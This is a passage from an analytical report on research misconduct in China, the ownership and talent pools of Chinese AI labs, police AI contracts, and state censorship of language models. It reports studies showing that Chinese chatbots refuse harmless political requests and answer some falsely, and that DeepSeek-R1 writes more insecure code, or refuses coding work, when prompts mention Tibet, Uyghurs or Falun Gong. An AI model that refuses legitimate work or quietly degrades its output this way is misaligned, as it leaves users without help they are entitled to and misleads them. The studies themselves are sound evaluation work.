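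PTI reports that Geng's videos triggered the investigation, but the dates in the notice suggest that this is only partly true. In the version reprinted in 科学网's *基金委通报31起科研不端和违规行为* (2026), at least ten of the bans start on 23 December 2025, three months before the first Tongji video. Those cases involved misconduct such as bought data and ghostwritten grant applications. The bans on the scientists Geng exposed start between 26 May and 9 June, before Xi's speech. The foundation was evidently already punishing misconduct before Geng's videos added famous scientists to its cases.

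Other institutions followed. On 1 September, 李 (2026) reported in *中南大学通报6起学术不端问题处理结果* that Central South University had published six misconduct rulings, for offences including doctoring images and trading in data.

### India, Iran and the West

All the basic ingredients of metric gaming also exist outside dictatorships. Britain began allocating university funding partly on past research performance in 1986, and several other countries have paid scientists bonuses for papers in top journals. Fisman and colleagues cite evidence that American scientists reviewing grants favour applicants who have cited them, that professional ties help candidates for promotion in Spain, and that family ties help people get academic jobs in Italy. In the United States, too, officials worry about companies relabelling expenses as research.

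Paper mills also have many customers outside China. Richardson and colleagues examined five journals linked to the broker that kept changing its list, and identified the nationality of authors for 13,288 documents. The largest groups were from India (26.4%), Iraq (19.3%) and Indonesia (12.2%). Retraction Watch reports an analysis that tied retracted papers directly to the sitting heads of eight of India's top 100 universities. In 2016, Springer and BioMed Central retracted 58 papers by authors in Iran over manipulated authorship and peer review.

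Rates of outright fraud are harder to compare. In a 2002 survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 0.2% to 0.5% admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. The figure for Chinese medical residents was 46.7%, but that survey also counted ghostwriting and covered trainee doctors rather than funded scientists. A check of more than 20,000 biomedical papers found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of them, so self-reports like those in the American survey probably miss a good deal of misconduct.

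Law places China among the countries with the worst retraction records, along with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Russia. These countries and Iran all want to climb the international rankings quickly, and their governments and universities pushed scientists to publish before there were enough good laboratories or experienced reviewers. India belongs in the same group, and its politics are much more open than China's, although Nord and colleagues now class it as an autocracy. The evidence fits rapid catch-up with crude targets at least as well as it fits authoritarian rule.

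Political control probably makes the problem worse in two ways. The central government sets the evaluation rules for nearly all of China's important universities, so a bad measure does damage at all of them at once, whereas an American university that adopts a bad bonus scheme mostly harms itself. Chinese scientists who suspect a powerful colleague of misconduct also have fewer places to take the evidence, because universities usually investigate their own deans and the courts and newspapers are less independent. Yi Rao, a neuroscientist at Peking University, told Times Higher Education (*Rise of Chinese social media sleuth ‘exposes research failures’*, 2026) that the problem would not have grown exponentially if China had dealt with misconduct in the early 2000s.

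### Is top-down correction quicker?

The authorities move quickly once they decide to act. Four universities removed or demoted senior professors within weeks. In the United States, misconduct cases against tenured professors can take years, partly because the accused have more rights to appeal and sue. Charlotte Goodburn of King's College London called the speed "unusual" even for China and attributed it to the threat to the country's reputation.

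Critics had publicly challenged the Tongji paper for nearly a year before the university confirmed the fraud, and the dismissals came 16 months after publication. Cases without a famous blogger can take much longer. On 5 November 2026 the National Health Commission announced penalties in 12 paper-mill cases, with funding bans of up to ten years. According to 科学网's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), one of the papers, by doctors at a hospital in Dalian, had appeared in September 2017. Western science also relies on volunteers to spot fraud, and its journals are slow too. Nature took until July 2026 to withdraw a paper that its own reviewers had doubted in 2022.

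Correction in China also looks selective. The NSFC notice names the scientists but mostly leaves their employers anonymous, using phrases such as "a certain university in Shanghai". Universities usually fire the first author, who is often junior, while the senior author loses an administrative post and the right to apply for grants or promotion for some years. Geng had accused six universities by the early summer. Law lists four that reacted swiftly and says the response from some has since slowed.

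By September Geng had moved to Hangzhou, where he owns 49% of a new company and a media firm owns the rest. He says the company will make popular science and he will keep making exposure videos, according to 快科技's *学术打假“耿同学”落户杭州开公司* (2026). Zhou Guohui, a former head of Zhejiang's science department, praised him for daring to tell the truth. But Zhou also told him to keep to the "correct orientation" and to speak up for outstanding companies and breakthroughs, according to 澎湃新闻's *曾举报多人学术不端问题的“耿同学”已落户杭州* (2026). This closely resembles what Lind calls smart authoritarianism, in which the Party tolerates a critic who helps it find out what its subordinates are hiding, as long as he doesn't blame the system.

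His accusations against the most powerful scientists are a harder test. On 14 July Geng accused a cancer specialist, elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2025, of reusing images across several papers. The same images had appeared in work by unrelated teams at two other universities, which Geng took as a sign that all of them had bought from the same paper mill. Neither the academy nor the specialist's university answered when Caixin Global called for comment.

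## Who builds advanced AI under authoritarian governments?

The companies that make China's best AI models work mostly outside the system that judges researchers by paper counts and national titles. They hire scientists from universities, but their money comes from customers and investors, who care little about how many articles an engineer has published.

### The owners

| Company | Owners | How its models earn money |
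|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with outside investors since June 2026 | Fees from developers |
| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba | Subscriptions and fees from developers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Shareholders on the Hong Kong exchange | Models installed for Chinese organisations, and fees from developers |
| MiniMax | Shareholders on the Hong Kong exchange | Chat and video apps, mostly outside China |
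| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Renting computers to firms that run AI |
| ByteDance | Its founders, staff and private investors | Advertising, apps and cloud services |

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until June 2026. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, which kept him in control. People had expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead the round instead. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

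State investors joined DeepSeek's second funding round in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the round raised nearly $16 billion and included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership, according to company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The deal valued the company at about $92 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most. China Mobile, a state-owned phone operator, supplied about 7.7% of the money, so it owns roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek.

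A shareholder that small can't outvote Liang, and Beijing has stronger ways to influence a company than buying shares in it. The funding round may matter more if DeepSeek gets into trouble. With state phone companies and much of Chinese industry among its owners, DeepSeek is more likely to be rescued than when it was a hedge fund's side project, so Kornai's soft budget constraint now describes it a little better.

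Zhipu, the Tsinghua spin-off, has been close to the state for longer. Investment funds belonging to several city governments bought stakes in it in 2025. MiniMax is less close to the state. Former engineers from SenseTime, a surveillance company, founded it in Shanghai in 2021. Its listing in January 2026 raised $619 million, and the shares doubled on the first day, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China.

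### What counts as success

A developer who rents a model can usually switch to a rival's within minutes, and finds out the same day if the model's code doesn't run. That is a much harsher test than a journal's reviewers applied to the Tongji cancer paper, and foreign customers have no reason to overlook failures.

Zhipu's market value in July 2026 was about 620 times its 2025 revenue, so shareholders were paying almost entirely for expected growth. Their expectations also change quickly. Jiang put the company's value at $95 billion in June, and CAISI put it at $65 billion in July. A company valued this way has a strong reason to appear to investors to be close to the frontier, and a high benchmark score is the quickest way to do so. In Luong's survey of the leading labs, the impressive scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are all self-reported.

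Chinese labs' domestic revenue is an imperfect measure of market demand. Officials subsidise customers' use of the labs' models and buy some licences outright, so part of that revenue reflects what officials want adopted. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Data centres there still used only 20–30% of their capacity in 2025, evidently because the provinces had found it easier to attract data centres than customers.

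State laboratories and universities depend on grants, projects and publications, and they mostly play a supporting role at the frontier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, publishes large datasets that companies can train on. The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes its own language models, but its robotics team built a robot-control system on a small Qwen model from Alibaba.

Publication gaming can still affect the companies through the people they hire and the papers they read. Many graduates come from universities that required papers, so their CVs may overstate their ability. But an employer can give them a coding test or take them on as interns, and an engineer who tries a method from a worthless paper loses a few days and some computing time. DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in Nature eight months after the model had made the company famous, so its standing with customers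 hardly depended on the paper.

The government's own statistics are more open to doubt. In July 2025 Chinese officials announced that the country had released 1,509 open models, more than any other country. Epoch AI's database listed only 337 from China at the end of that year, compared with 622 from the United States. Luong notes that some trackers count every modified version as a new model, which favours China because its developers have adapted so many Western models.

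### Why give the models away?

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish those of their best models. Chinese labs probably do this mainly because followers find it hard to charge leaders' prices. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Chinese consumers are also less willing to pay for software, according to Luong, so a lab loses less revenue by making its model free.

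Open weights also help with two problems specific to Chinese companies. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in China can run Moonshot's Kimi on its own machines. Moonshot also has too few chips, and it doesn't need to use them to serve customers who run the model themselves.

New companies gain attention, which helps them recruit and raise money. They also save work by building on one another's models. DeepSeek used Qwen as the base for a smaller version of R1, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to write captions for videos. That captioning model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025.

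Luong thinks this sharing starts a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Chinese models took the lead in downloads in August 2025, and by the end of that year developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. But most variants adapt a model to a narrow task, such as captioning, which does little to help Alibaba train its next large model. A second loop, in which factories that use AI supply new training data, is still mostly a hope. Luong's example is a Guangdong factory where AI inspection saves about $140,000 a year.

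The labs probably learn more from one another's published methods. DeepSeek popularised the large-scale use of an existing design called mixture-of-experts, in which only part of a model works on each token, and published its methods for other labs to read. This seems to have brought Chinese labs closer together in ability. In April 2026 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had models of about equal ability, with much smaller gaps between them than between China and the United States. Open publication can't put China ahead, though, because American labs can read the same papers.

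Beijing encourages openness, and its 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms. Luong does not settle whether the approach is a preference or an adaptation to the chip shortage. The order of events suggests that the companies mostly decided for themselves. Moonshot kept its main models closed until July 2025. Baidu, whose head had argued for years that closed models were better, published its weights only in June 2025. Both changed course after DeepSeek's success.

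If openness is a commercial choice, companies can reverse it. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. A Chinese lab that took the lead would have the same reasons for secrecy as OpenAI. Forecasters who rely on downloading and testing Chinese models could then lose their best evidence when they most need it.

### Where the researchers train and work

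The best data on AI researchers cover people who publish at NeurIPS, the conference where China became the largest contributor in 2025. The think tank MacroPolo traced where the 2019 and 2022 authors had studied and worked, and two groups have since done the same for 2025. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reported the first results in March 2026, from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. In September, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors.

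The two agree on the direction. According to The Economist, 51% of the authors had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share had fallen from 20% to 12%. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of all the authors, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for 1%. Carnegie Endowment's figures are somewhat higher for China:

| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | China | United States |
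|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 57% | 13% |
| Work there | 41% | 34% |
| Of those with a first degree from there, share who work there | 69% | 89% |

In 2022 the United States employed 46% of the authors and China 27%. China later overtook the United States, partly by training more researchers and partly by keeping more of them. In 2022 only 57% of those with Chinese first degrees worked in China.

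The table also shows that the United States relies much more than China on researchers trained abroad. If 57% of the authors trained in China and 69% of those stayed, home-trained researchers working in China make up about 39% of the total. China employs 41% of the total, so only about one in twenty of its researchers trained elsewhere. By the same calculation, home-trained researchers working in the United States make up about 12% of the total. The country employs 34%, so about two-thirds of its researchers trained abroad. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, the same share as had an American one.

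China is trying to recruit more foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire abroad, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet for every researcher trained in the United States who works in China, 30 trained in China work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Political control and the language may both deter foreigners, and the data can't separate their effects. Either way, China has to find nearly all its talent among its own 1.4 billion people, while the United States can recruit from around the world.

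More Chinese researchers are returning home from abroad. Of the Chinese authors in The Economist's sample who had earned a graduate degree abroad, 28% now work in China, up from 12% in 2019. Across all the sciences, the number of researchers returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026).

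Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, instead tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. These researchers were already established in the United States by 2019, whereas The Economist's figure includes recent graduates, who have fewer ties to the country and better offers from home than earlier graduates had. Both results can therefore be true, and together they suggest that America is keeping the Chinese researchers it already has but attracting fewer new ones.

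A few returners can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, went home and founded Moonshot in 2023. But China also loses researchers to America. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, helped develop ResNet, a way of training much deeper neural networks. The paper on ResNet is the most cited of the century, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Google DeepMind.

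More than half of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers had never studied or worked outside China, according to *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). About a quarter had spent time in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. An update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), reports that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in America.

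These return rates are a poor guide to Chinese researchers in general, because the sample includes only people who had worked on DeepSeek's models. Those who stayed at Google or Stanford had little chance of appearing in it. The finding about home-grown staff is more useful, because it shows that a Chinese lab can get close to the frontier without sending people abroad to learn how. According to The Economist, none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree.

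American companies still pay more, at least at the top. The Qiming Plan, a Chinese government scheme to bring researchers home, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. DeepSeek has advertised research jobs paying up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, roughly $210,000. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people receive offers like that, but they may contribute more to frontier AI than thousands of conference authors.

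Researchers who had recently moved back to China told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment. None of the reported reasons concerned Chinese politics, though recent returnees might not volunteer complaints about the government to a foreign magazine. American politics did come up. Purdue University withdrew offers from more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

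The Economist expects China to have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028 if the past decade's trend continues. NeurIPS data probably overstate China's lead, as the magazine acknowledges, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and the leading American labs publish little.

### The Gulf states and Russia

In the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia, state bodies and state-owned companies do much of the AI development themselves. Of the three, the Emirates came closest to the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. It topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models.

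The lead over other open models did not last. Two years later, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42, a company chaired by the president's brother, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a year-old version of Alibaba's Qwen. The country has increasingly invested in models developed by others. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, owns a stake in OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to use a huge new data centre there.

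Saudi Arabia followed in May 2025 with Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain buys Nvidia chips for data centres and develops ALLaM, a model designed for Arabic. Its success depends on whether it gives the government an AI industry and good Arabic software, which it can do without a model that competes with Claude or Gemini.

Russia has more engineers but fewer chips. Its main developers are Sber, a majority state-owned bank, and Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Sber trained its own 702-billion-parameter model and published the weights in November 2025. Yandex said it trained one of its flagship models starting from Qwen's weights. Sanctions restrict Russia's purchases of advanced chips, and the digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022.

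None of the three had a model near the top of the general rankings in late 2026. Developers who start from a Chinese company's weights rarely get far ahead of that company, and Chinese models are months behind American ones. A reasonable guess is that models from Russia and the Gulf are more than a year behind American ones, though few outsiders test them closely enough to measure the gap.

In The Economist's ranking of countries, only about 0.5% of top AI researchers work in the Emirates and about 0.2% each in Saudi Arabia and Russia, compared with 37% in China. Money can pay for chips and a few hundred specialists, but none of the three has dozens of companies competing for customers and staff, as China does. A forecaster asked whether any autocracy other than China will build one of the world's ten best models by 2030 should probably start with a probability below 5%. The most likely route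 is for a Gulf fund to buy control of a foreign lab.

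## What does party control cost AI developers, and what does it give them?

State bodies own only small stakes in companies such as DeepSeek, but the Party sets the rules for every Chinese developer, and its police forces are important customers for one kind of AI. Police spending has helped some companies. Official rules and interventions have delayed others and cost them money, and some of the likely harm would take years to appear.

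### What police contracts gave facial-recognition firms

The best evidence that political control can help AI companies comes from facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local government contracts and with the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with the industry ministry.

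When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money to spend, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate using only the unrest that weather helped to predict. Weather affects whether people gather, but gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. This estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

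The police purchases seem to have helped limit unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more of this technology, weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. AI that schools, banks and hospitals bought made no such difference.

Beraja and colleagues then compared each company's output before and after its first contract with police in an area with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, companies had each registered about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, about five of them for commercial customers such as shops. Their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body.

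The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. Police contracts led to about five more commercial products than contracts from other public bodies in similar areas. But the gain fell to two products, which could be due to chance, after Beraja and colleagues controlled for company size and contract value. They argue that controlling for contract value removes part of the real effect, since a large payment is one of the ways a police contract helps. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, with the same controls, the gain was about 1.6 products and unlikely to be due to chance.

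A police contract can help a company sell to shops because the company gets to train on police data. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could handle at least 30 million faces. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, set out why more police data could either help or harm a company's commercial work. In simplified form:

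change in commercial software = better algorithms + better tools for handling data − staff diverted to police work − private data that police data replaces

To find out which effects were larger, they compared companies whose first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person with companies whose first came from an area with few. The contracts with more data led to about two more commercial products over three years. Companies also bid less for contracts that came with more data, which suggests that they valued the data.

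### Does this carry over to language models?

Government data probably helps language models only a little, since they learn mainly from text and code. Beraja and colleagues think medical records and satellite images could also help AI developers, since governments hold much of that data. A Chinese lab with access to hospital records might build a better medical model, but that alone would not make its general-purpose model better at writing software.

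The history of the leading labs also suggests that police contracts did little to prepare companies to build language models. Megvii and Yitu, big facial-recognition firms that had such contracts, are not near the front, and none of the leading labs began in that business. The industry's clearest contribution has been people, such as the former SenseTime engineers who founded MiniMax.

Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions, and they do not claim that China's rise in AI came mainly from repression. Ten extra products are valuable to a facial-recognition company, but a frontier lab needs one exceptional model.

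Police demand may have held back other kinds of AI. An earlier version of the data study, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), warned that surveillance states' demand could distort innovation and use up resources that others need. Chinese researchers were unusually strong in computer vision around 2020, when OpenAI was focusing on large language models. Police money may be part of the reason, but the dataset covers only facial-recognition companies, so it can't show whether that money drew engineers away from work on language.

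Another part of the argument applies better to language models. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government with a lasting need for AI can more credibly promise not to seize AI companies' property. Beijing wants language models for its economy and its armed forces, so it has a strong reason to leave the labs alone. But Beijing also had good reasons to value Alibaba, and they did not protect the company in 2020.

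### Political tests before release

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before releasing the chatbot to the public. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024.

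A technical standard from early 2024 sets specific thresholds for the assessment. Developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. It should also refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

Enforcement continues after release. From April to July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported that the start-up Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

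China's approval rules apply to AI services offered to the public there, so a lab can train a model and experiment with it privately without approval. The rules therefore delay product launches more than research. The number of registered services suggests that the approval process keeps few competitors out, although it probably takes up a larger share of a start-up's staff than of Alibaba's.

### What the models refuse

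Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

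The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four and was the only one released before the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot establish that the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

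*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a tighter comparison by changing only one detail of a request. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse to help with a political activity set in China than with the same activity set in a foreign or fictional country. They also tended to refuse requests to organise people, even for a peaceful demonstration in support of the government. Karpa and colleagues described the same priority among Chinese internet censors. But the models were cruder than the human censors, because they also refused some plain criticism that posed little risk of protest. Companies have good reason to block more than necessary if they fear punishment for allowing too much.

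American government testers also found censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models. The rates were still low. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to promote American AI, but they broadly match the academics' findings.

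Models from other countries also show political bias. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models on political figures in six languages and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly to suit each company's home audience. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, with DeepSeek. China differs in that its law requires the restrictions for every public chatbot in the country.

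### Does censorship make the models worse?

Party control seems to make little difference on most tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. It beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, with 93.1% against 91.8%. In Chinese, it was also about as censored as any model CAISI had tested, and its answers matched roughly 26% of Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

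DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, four months after releasing it. The new version was more censored in Chinese than the original, but it scored higher on seven of the eight ability tests that NIST lists. DeepSeek had presumably improved its training in other ways, so censorship may still have lowered the scores. Any such loss was much smaller than the gain from four months of ordinary progress.

DeepSeek may have added much of R1's censorship late in training, after the long and expensive stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek used in making R1, gave censored answers to only about 13% of 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. Testing only questions that R1 was known to censor exaggerates the difference between the two models.

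The American company Perplexity tried to undo R1's censorship with further training, and says the resulting model, *R1 1776*, kept R1's abilities in mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had badly damaged R1, removing it might have raised its scores. But Perplexity was testing its own product, and later training would not restore any political books or articles that DeepSeek had left out from the beginning.

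The best evidence of harm to ordinary work comes from computer code. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, each worded 121 ways, and ran each version five times. Cyber Daily reports that without political wording, 19% of R1's code had serious security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western model. R1's figure rose to 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

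CrowdStrike reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that political triggers in prompts raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's programs with security flaws by up to 50%, from about 19% to about 28%. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek did this deliberately. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something bad, which then affected its other work (quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*). R1 also refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, even when it had already planned a good answer, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

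A bank or a game studio would rarely use such words, so the average harm is small. Foreign developers do not seem to mind much either, since NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Censorship could do more harm if models start to do research on their own. An AI economist that avoids certain facts about China would give bad advice, and its users might not notice.

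### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company that had grown out of Alibaba, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, which Beraja and colleagues describe as detention. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. That summer the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. Alibaba's shares in New York lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022.

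The damage to new companies is harder to measure. In 2024 the Financial Times used figures from the data company IT Juzi to report that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was probably much smaller, because databases can take years to record a young company. COVID lockdowns, a property slump and higher American interest rates also discouraged investors in this period.

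Alibaba and Tencent, which build their own AI models and invest in other companies' models, lost much of their market value during the crackdown, just as OpenAI was developing the models that led to ChatGPT. This may explain part of China's lag in 2023, but nobody has separated the crackdown's effect from that of American chip controls, which became much stricter in October 2022. The crackdown evidently did no lasting damage to the supply of founders, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023.

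### Pressure to use Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, after the success of R1, to train its next model on chips from Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the problems had delayed a launch planned for May.

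If the account is right, this is the clearest case of official pressure slowing a leading Chinese lab. But the pressure may also help Chinese AI in the long run. Huawei needs demanding customers to improve its chips, and Chinese labs that could train on Huawei's chips would no longer depend on decisions in Washington. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing is apparently willing to accept slower progress now to become more independent later.

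### Passports and foreign takeovers

Restrictions on travel and on sales of companies have had less time to affect results. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports.

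These limits probably do a lab little harm in its first year, because its engineers can still read foreign papers and talk to foreign colleagues online. The greater risk is to recruitment, since a Chinese researcher at Stanford may hesitate to move home if it means giving up the right to leave again. China employs few foreign-trained researchers, so even a sharp drop in returnees would hardly affect its total number of researchers. But a returnee founded Moonshot, and employee counts would not reflect the loss of such a founder.

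A dispute over the start-up Manus raised a similar problem for investors. Its founders built an AI agent in China and moved the company to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and the Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase.

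Investors in a start-up usually make their money when it lists on a stock exchange or when a larger company buys it. Beijing has made a sale to an American buyer look very unlikely, even for a company that has moved abroad. Zhipu and MiniMax have shown that investors can still make money through Hong Kong listings, so for now the lack of American buyers mainly hurts companies too small to list. Some founders may respond by starting their companies abroad. A fall in the number of good young Chinese AI companies would probably take several years to affect the country's best models.

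### American interventions

The American government also restricts its AI companies, and it became much more active in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month had set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, despite the order's statement that it does not create one.

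The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos set back the frontier of released models for 19 days. That was a larger disruption than any single act of Chinese censorship, though it probably did little harm to American research. Repeated withdrawals would do more harm, because a company that can't sell a model has less money to train the next one.

Washington has also put political pressure on developers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But the neutrality order covers only government purchases, whereas Chinese rules cover every public chatbot.

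Companies can also challenge the government more easily in the United States. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the decision while the case continued. An appeals court in Washington let a related measure stand. Alibaba paid its fine without going to court. An American company may still lose, and a lawsuit takes much longer than 19 days. The right to sue matters most to investors judging whether a company will still belong to its owners in ten years.

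Open weights limit what either government can do after a release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Beijing turned against a Kimi model whose weights Moonshot had published, officials could stop Moonshot from offering it, but people around the world could keep running their copies. Officials have to act before the release to control such a model, so a Chinese ban on publishing weights would be a more serious warning than another campaign against chatbots.

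## How far behind the frontier are Chinese models?

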